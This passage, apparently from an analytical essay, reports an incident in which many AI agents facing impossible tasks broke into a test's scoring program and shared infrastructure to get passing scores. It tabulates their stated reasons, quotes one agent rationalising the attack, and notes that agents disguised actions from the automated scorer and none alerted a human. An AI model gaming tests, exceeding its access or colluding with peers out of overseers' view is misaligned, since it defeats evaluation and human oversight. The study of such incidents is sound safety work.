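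Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators used AI tools to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. These agents had joined when the attack was growing fastest, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
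| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| See what was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Most of these reasons are easy to understand. A student who breaks into a teacher's office to look at the marking scheme could give several of them. The agents also used ideas such as permission and ethics in recognisable ways. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely limited what they did. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In another case, two agents were using a system that the agents had already broken into. One asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when the second objected that this would be social engineering, which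 means manipulating a person to get access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they disguised what they were doing, they were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

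The incident fits Cannell's claim that an AI can be dangerous even if its thoughts are not alien. It also illustrates why the criterion matters. The agents' written reasoning contains the relevant concepts, including the idea that the attack was wrong, but the agents usually gave more weight to a passing score and the shared project. The number of agents may have had an effect similar to that of the number of samples in the toy calculation. Once one agent found a way in, hundreds of others could use it, even though few would have found it alone. The comparison is loose because the agents learned from one another, so they were not independent samples.

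The evidence about the agents' reasons has several weaknesses. Written reasoning may leave out or misstate what led a model to act. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the investigators were unsure what parts of some agents' reasoning meant. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of commands, though the ones the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. The investigators saw no agents trying to alter their written reasoning. They suggest this may be partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning, so a different training method might make the reasons harder to read.

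Some of the agents' messages seemed too brief for people to understand on their own, yet newly arrived agents often appeared to understand them at once. METR suggests that the agents shared a lot of implicit context because they were running the same or similar models on similar tasks. This resembles the finding that language models agree more closely with one another than with other kinds of system, and the shared context may have helped the agents coordinate. The investigators, by contrast, began work more than two weeks after the attack and relied heavily on AI tools to get through over a thousand very long transcripts.
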